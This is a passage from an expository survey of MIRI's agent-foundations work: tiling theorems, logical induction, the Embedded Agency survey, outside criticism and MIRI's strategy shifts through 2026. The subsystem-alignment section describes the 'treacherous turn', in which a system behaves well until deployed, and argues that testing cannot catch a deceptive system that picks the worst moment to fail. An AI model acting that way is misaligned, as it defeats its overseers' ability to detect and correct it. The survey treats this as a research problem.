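The two ≈ steps apply the self-trust theorem, under which the agent's expectation today matches what it expects its later expectation to be. The middle step follows from the agent's decision rule. After B's k turns, the agent will pick the action it rates highest, so it will rate its own choice at least as high as B's next one. This step needs the main assumption because the later agent has to judge its own choice in a history where B was acting in its place.

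Appel said that he had not checked one step with full rigour, and he listed nine obstacles. Several concern how predictable the rival must be, because the agent has to calculate B's actions in advance. If B even observes its surroundings before acting, the proof fails, because the agent would have to simulate those surroundings too. The result is therefore of little use for a successor as capable as the agent, which is the case that tiling was supposed to address.

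Forgetting also undermines an agent's trust in its future self. Suppose the agent remembers only its recent actions and assumes that before then it behaved as it usually does. If B takes over for longer than the memory lasts, the later agent will have forgotten the start of the takeover and will assume it was in charge then. Its opinions will be about the wrong history, so the present agent can't rely on them.

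The number of turns has to stay fixed because each extra turn adds more approximate equalities, and all of them have to be accurate at once. If the number of turns grew over time, new equalities might keep being added before the old ones had become accurate. Appel compared the agent to someone who is sure that steady swimming would get them to a distant island but stays ashore because they can't be certain they will choose to keep swimming at every stroke.

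A formula that depends only on actions leaves out most decision problems that involve predictors. When the agent recalculates past rounds of Newcomb's problem, it finds that taking the extra prize would always have paid more, so it learns to take it. Some predictors can also violate the main assumption. For example, an environment could simulate the agent and penalise whichever action it takes. The agent then comes to value "I take an action" at 0 but each particular action at 1/2, because each action would have avoided the penalty about half the time.

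### Appel's attempt at a general argument

Later in 2018 Appel tried to avoid some of these obstacles in "Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)". The agent in this post conditions on its own actions, as in Garrabrant's examples, and on each turn picks both an action and a successor program. Appel made four assumptions:

- The agent expects the same utility from "I do whatever I choose" as from the particular thing it will choose.
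- The environment is fair, in the sense that learning that the agent itself takes an action is not bad news about what a rival would achieve with the same action and successors.
- By the time the agent acts, it has worked out what each rival would do next, so it can copy any of them.
- The agent trusts its later expectations even on the supposition that it takes a particular action x now: E_now(E_later(U) | x) = E_now(U | x).

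The assumption about copying removes an ordinary reason for an agent to modify itself. In Appel's example, the environment rewards a hamster dance whose steps the agent only half remembers. The agent might want to turn into a program that knows the dance, but if it can compute that program's next move, it can make the move without changing.

The argument is by contradiction. Suppose the agent expects a rival successor to do better than a successor that maximises expected utility, as the agent itself does. The maximising successor could copy the rival's next action and then hand over to whatever program the rival would have chosen, so it will expect at least as much utility from its own choice as from the rival's. The present agent knows this and trusts the successor's expectations, so it can't expect the rival to do better. The argument covers only one step ahead, so errors have less chance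 to build up, and the agent can wait until its next turn to work out the rival's action.

Appel had thought the assumption about conditional trust plausible when the later agent is certain to give x probability 1 if and only if x is true. A commenter objected that a logical inductor never becomes certain of a true but undecidable sentence, and proposed moving the condition inside the later expectation. Appel replied that this would break the proof, and that he needed the property only for sentences like "I take action x", which the later agent can check. The commenter noted that such a sentence must then be settled by the later agent's turn, not just eventually. Appel agreed, and added that he had become less confident about conditional trust in general.

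Exploration causes a problem that Appel could not resolve. The proof requires the successor always to pick the option it rates highest, and an exploring successor sometimes doesn't. But without exploration, the agent's expectations about actions it never takes can be nonsense, as in the five-and-ten problem. According to Appel, a logical inductor's guarantees apply to an action only if the action's probabilities over all turns sum to infinity. The proof also uses exact equalities, but a logical inductor satisfies the relevant equalities only in the limit.

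### The 2025 theorems

*Understanding Trust* (2025), by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, contains tiling theorems for updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. The authors call their results mathematical sketches. One version, UDT 1.1, uses the agent's prior to choose the best complete policy, which lists a response to every possible observation. The other, UDT 1.0, chooses the response to each observation separately.

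For UDT 1.1, Demski and his co-authors assume only that a policy's expected utility depends on the outward behaviour it produces. Any policy in which the agent rewrites itself then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without the rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They found this unsatisfying because the agent makes one enormous decision at the start and has no later decisions to trust.

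UDT 1.0 makes each decision separately and can fail to coordinate them. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button twice and forgets the first press before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, it expects $4 from pressing red and $2 from pressing green, so it presses red. Such an agent could gain by rewriting itself. One theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes that these traps are absent. The authors criticise this as close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

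In their strongest theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision rule. The theorem assumes that each self-modification changes only one response, and that forcing a response this way is worth the same as being about to give that response anyway. It also assumes that the agent knows it follows UDT 1.0 and is sure that its separate choices fit together. These assumptions, along with one more, imply that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

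The remaining assumption is the most demanding. It requires the agent's expected utility, given that one of its responses will be "whatever turns out best", to be at least as high as if it knew the best response. Demski and his co-authors compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Both 2018 arguments rely on a similar assumption, that "whatever I choose" is worth the same as the particular choice.

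An agent with limited computing power would not normally meet this condition, and logical induction can't yet provide the updateless agent the theorem describes. A logical inductor's early prices are nearly arbitrary, so an agent should not be bound by what it would have chosen based on them. The authors want it to use what it has learned since, unless it has a good reason not to.

They illustrate this with a perfect predictor that tosses a coin. On heads it asks you for $10, and on tails it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Suppose the coin has an unknown bias and you see some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what you would have done after seeing those same tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If it averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore the ones you saw and pay.

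An appendix describes unpublished work by Eisenstat that might give a logical inductor something like a prior. Eisenstat treats each day's complete list of prices as an observation. If tomorrow's list is Q, then today's probability for a sentence conditional on that list is the price Q assigns to the sentence, so tomorrow's change in prices counts as an ordinary Bayesian update. A sentence that spells out a whole price list is too long for today's market to price, so Eisenstat can choose its probability without letting traders exploit the choice. But his conditions need strengthening, because they still allow a reasoner to be certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's.

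*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an undated and unsigned draft on the website of the alignment researcher Eduard Kapelko, tries to replace the chess-move assumption with learning. It uses the agents of Oesterheld and colleagues and argues that if such an agent tries every relevant pair of responses infinitely often, its expected gain from modifying itself averages to zero over time. This brings back exploration, and the argument also assumes that each pair of responses has a fixed average reward, which excludes payoffs like Garrabrant's that change with the market's expectations. Even with an average gain of zero, the agent could still want to rewrite itself on rare occasions, and a single permanent rewrite could end the tiling.

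## The Embedded Agency survey and the judgements made of the work

Many of the obstacles to the tiling proofs arise because an agent is part of the world it reasons about. Other parts of that world can predict or copy the agent, and it must also model its own later self. This is the theme of *Embedded Agency*, which Demski and Garrabrant first released in October 2018, partly as a series of hand-drawn pictures, and substantially expanded in August 2020.

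"Embedded Agency" describes itself as an informal survey. It organises open problems and explains why they are hard, but it proves no new results, so any claim in it is only as strong as the earlier result or argument behind it.

### What an embedded agent is

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who is playing real life. Alexei sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Since he is not in the game, he never has to think about himself. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't store an accurate model of it, and whichever action she chooses is just another fact about that world.

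AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, resembles Alexei. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, gives more weight to shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. But no program can compute AIXI, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

An embedded agent like Emmy has no clearly defined input and output channels. It is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it. Demski and Garrabrant use these features to divide the subject into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment, though they warn that the areas are closely connected.

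### Where the earlier results went

*Embedded Agency* treats the five-and-ten problem and the trouble with exploration as part of decision theory. Its main example is an agent that searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Let P be the statement that if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing. If P had a proof, an agent that searched for long enough would find it and take the $5. P would then be true, because the first half is correct and the second half is an if-statement whose condition is false. The agent's axioms are enough to prove that P would be true if it had a proof, so by Löb's theorem they prove P, and the agent takes the $5. A proof causes the mistake here, whereas Eisenstat's repair for the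 market version of the problem relied on a short proof about the payoff.

A card game illustrates the same point as Garrabrant's hidden bit. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows her low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses nothing half the time and $1 the other half, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob can only say 1/2, and she loses 25 cents every time. She would therefore like to commit to hiding even a low card, although once she has drawn one, showing it would save her 25 cents.

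The survey discusses logical uncertainty under embedded world-models. After the first release, Demski and Garrabrant expanded this discussion and added a section on self-reference, in which they argue that a perfect model of the world can be impossible, not just too large. For example, if the builders of an unfinished road will look at any map of its final route and then build something else, no map can be right. Two players of rock-paper-scissors who can predict each other face the same difficulty.

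Game theorists avoid the paradox by having each player choose every move with probability 1/3, but this solution assumes the players already know how their opponents behave. If they had to learn it by simulating each other, each simulation would contain another, without end. Reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, are one way to avoid this regress. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle itself, and it answers at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. Agents with this device can treat other agents as ordinary parts of the world, but the theory still assumes they have unlimited computing power.

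The discussion of logical uncertainty connects the trolling results to everyday reasoning about evidence. To test a hypothesis, a Bayesian needs to know how strongly it predicted each observation. Someone who hasn't worked out what the hypothesis implies can't tell how well it did, so the problem also arises outside mathematics. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that updating a prior on theorems works badly unless the domain is restricted and the prior carefully designed, a conclusion compatible with Eisenstat's prior. They call logical induction "an early attempt" at a theory of learning that allows for mathematical uncertainty.

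Robust delegation concerns an agent that hands its goals to a more capable successor. It includes the tiling problem, the Löbian obstacle, the question of self-trust and the problem of building an AI system that reliably helps people. Demski and Garrabrant group these because an embedded agent's future self is, to the agent, another part of the environment. For example, a person may plan a route to a new city without planning every step, and trust their future self to manage the rest.

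It is hard to say when such trust is justified. An agent that trusts its later self because it trusts its own proofs runs into the Löbian obstacle. One that trusts its later self for no reason may put off a task for ever, because it can always do it later. "Embedded Agency" judged that the existing results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as one that looks for an acceptable outcome instead of the best one.

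Tiling also matters for proposals that would make an agent less dangerous by having it optimise less hard. Taylor's "quantilizer" starts from a range of actions that people trust on average, ranks them by an imperfect score, and picks at random from the top fraction f. If the score is wrong by at most c on average over the trusted range, it overestimates the chosen action by at most c/f on average, or 100 times c for the top 1%. But nothing in particular leads a quantilizer to build successors that also optimise less hard, so Demski and Garrabrant doubt that it would tile.

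Subsystem alignment, the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against it, owes little to logical induction. Its central idea is that a search for good solutions may turn up something that itself pursues a goal, possibly the wrong one. Evolution, for example, selected for reproduction and produced humans who want many other things. Demski and Garrabrant take this idea from an essay by Yudkowsky and from the 2019 paper "Risks from Learned Optimization", by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, including Garrabrant. They also draw on Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well only until its developers have deployed it.

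Demski and Garrabrant use a simple case to show why testing may not detect this. Suppose you need a program that only ever prints 1, and you can't read its code. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To rule these out by observation, you would have to wait longer than the slowest of them takes to print its first 0, and that wait grows faster than any computable function of program length. This is a worst case, but they argue that a deceptive system would choose to fail at the worst moment.

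The boundaries between the areas are partly a matter of choice. One reader of the forum version of *Embedded Agency* remarked that even an agent outside its world could have an "ontological crisis", in which a better theory of the world has no place for what the agent values. The grouping can also change how progress looks. MIRI had expected little progress in 2016 on trusting smarter successors and significant progress on getting AI systems to learn values and tolerate errors, but the opposite happened. In *2018 Research Plans and Predictions* (2018), MIRI grouped most of this work under "robust delegation" and acknowledged that the grouping made its forecasts look more accurate than they had been.

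### Reducing confusion

Demski and Garrabrant present embedded agency as an intellectual puzzle and leave aside the argument about whether AI developers need the answer. The problems largely come from an older MIRI agenda, which listed them as things worth understanding in order to make AI safe, and this led readers to look for a direct link between each problem and a particular accident. Demski and Garrabrant worried that developers would build powerful systems while still using the wrong basic concepts, not that a system would cause harm because it was "bad at counterfactuals". This would be like trying to reach the Moon before anyone understood Newtonian mechanics. They also thought that curiosity encourages researchers to recheck their assumptions, whereas someone in a hurry for a practical result may settle for shaky ones.

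MIRI calls this aim "deconfusion". In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Soares defines it as becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". As an example, he recalls wondering at age ten how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. By age 20 he could think about infinity clearly, because he had learned the coherent concepts that mathematicians had worked out.

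Soares agreed that machine learning researchers had no use for logical induction and said they were not supposed to. Logical induction excited him because, a few years earlier, nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts. He also admitted that people had to judge this kind of progress mostly from abstract arguments, with little support from concrete demonstrations. This makes it hard for anyone outside the institute to tell whether the work is succeeding.

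### What outsiders thought

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led the funder's work on technical AI safety, explained his own doubts about "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's attempt to describe good reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. He agreed that theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying, and that nobody should feel safe with an advanced AI system without a good account of what it was doing. But he doubted that MIRI's approach would provide one.

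Rice and Manheim (2022) recount in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* that Dewey thought AIXI did not seem to have been applicable to real systems, and that ideal descriptions might be too demanding to apply to practical ones. He was also troubled that few AI researchers strongly supported the work, even among those who shared MIRI's concerns. He saw more promise in training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

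Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would help significantly if researchers did little other alignment work, and about a 10% chance once he allowed for the alternatives. He still favoured funding the work at roughly its existing scale, because few others would do it if MIRI did not.

Soares replied that MIRI didn't expect each theoretical problem to prevent one particular failure. Rice and Manheim quote him as expecting a better understanding of something like counterfactual reasoning to help "in a gestalt way" with many failures. He also argued that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will face logical as well as empirical uncertainty, so its designers should understand both. He compared the likely benefits to those of Bayesian theory in machine learning, but he had no example of MIRI's own theory improving a working system.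 Much of Dewey's remaining hope for the theory rested on the possibility that advanced AI would look quite unlike the machine learning of 2017. The most capable systems since then have still come from machine learning, which strengthens Dewey's case for doubting the theory.

Open Philanthropy nevertheless increased its support later in 2017, to $3.75 million over three years. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), it gave as a main reason a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed, highly regarded machine learning researcher. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. Its advisers' opinions, taken together, still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, but it now saw a stronger case that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely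 valuable".

In *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), MIRI described this as a favourable update about its technical output. The review is better evidence for the quality of the 2016 paper than for the attempts to build on it. Open Philanthropy said it would not usually make such a grant based on one review.

Part of the disagreement came from uncertainty about what MIRI was trying to achieve. Rice and Manheim distinguish four arguments for the research:

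- **Incidental utility:** it is of some use for AI safety, whether or not it deserves priority.
- **Deconfusion:** people need clearer concepts to make advanced AI safe, even if no exact theory comes of them.
- **Precise specification:** an exact theory of rationality would let people build at least one advanced system that they understand.
- **Prediction:** an exact theory would let people predict how any advanced system will behave, including one built by methods they don't understand.

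Critics reply that other research, including work on machine learning, may clear up the same confusions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that MIRI's theories will ever be exact enough to support the many steps between them and a real system, and Christiano suspects that the details of good reasoning are messy. Wei Dai worried that the research might advance AI's capabilities more than its safety, and gave this as one reason he had stopped working on decision theory.

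Rice and Manheim don't try to settle the debate, but their distinctions make logical induction easier to judge. Logical induction reduced confusion about guesswork in mathematics, but it is far from a specification for building an agent. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the prediction argument, although some critics, including Dewey, seemed to attribute it to MIRI.

### MIRI's changes of direction

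While Garrabrant and Demski worked on embedded agency, MIRI's leaders turned much of their attention to other projects, which began in 2017 and which MIRI outlined the next year. Neural networks are trained by gradient descent, a method of repeated small corrections, and one goal was to find an alternative with designs that people could understand from the start. Another was to make parts of a system's thinking transparent. The researchers tested their ideas by writing software, so the projects could use engineers as well as the unusual kind of mathematician the older work required. Soares said embedded agency remained a major focus.

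He also announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. He feared that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and he said researchers thought more freely when they did not have to consider this danger before having an idea. He expected the policy to make it harder to attract staff and money and to get useful criticism. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the policy was useful, if only because others could learn from its consequences.

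In the same post, Soares wrote that he had found a solution to the original version of the tiling problem and that a paper would eventually follow. Two years later, MIRI's review of its public research mentioned no such paper. Without a published proof, nobody outside MIRI could check the result or compare it with Eisenstat's and Appel's arguments.

In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the private projects had "largely failed", in that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as their main focus. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Progress had also been too slow, given how soon they thought advanced AI might arrive. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the research or moved on to new experiments.

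This verdict did not apply to the public theoretical work. In the same review, MIRI named Garrabrant's "Cartesian Frames" and the "infra-Bayesianism" of Vanessa Kosoy and Appel as its most interesting public research of the year. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of reasoning for when the truth may not be among the hypotheses an agent considers, the situation that makes Bayesian beliefs oscillate.

Garrabrant's project returned to the boundary between an agent and its environment. Most theories take that boundary as given, along with fixed channels for input and output. "Cartesian Frames" treats the boundary as depending on how one divides up a physical situation. Two identical robots, for example, might count as two agents or as one agent that controls both bodies. Garrabrant used the framework to study agents within agents. He also used it to study the order in which choices happen, because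 the usual idea of "before" and "after" causes trouble when a predictor has already acted on a choice the agent has yet to make.

MIRI stopped supporting this research group in 2024. In January, it judged it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and made public communication and policy change its top priority (MIRI, 2024). It then announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would part ways with MIRI at the end of June and continue independently. Demski also lost his job, and wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team.

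The research now has no clear place in MIRI's strategy. MIRI planned to spend 2026 on communications and governance work aimed at halting the development of superintelligence (MIRI, 2025). In autumn 2026, it was publishing news analysis and policy memos, including one on China's willingness to cooperate on AI governance.
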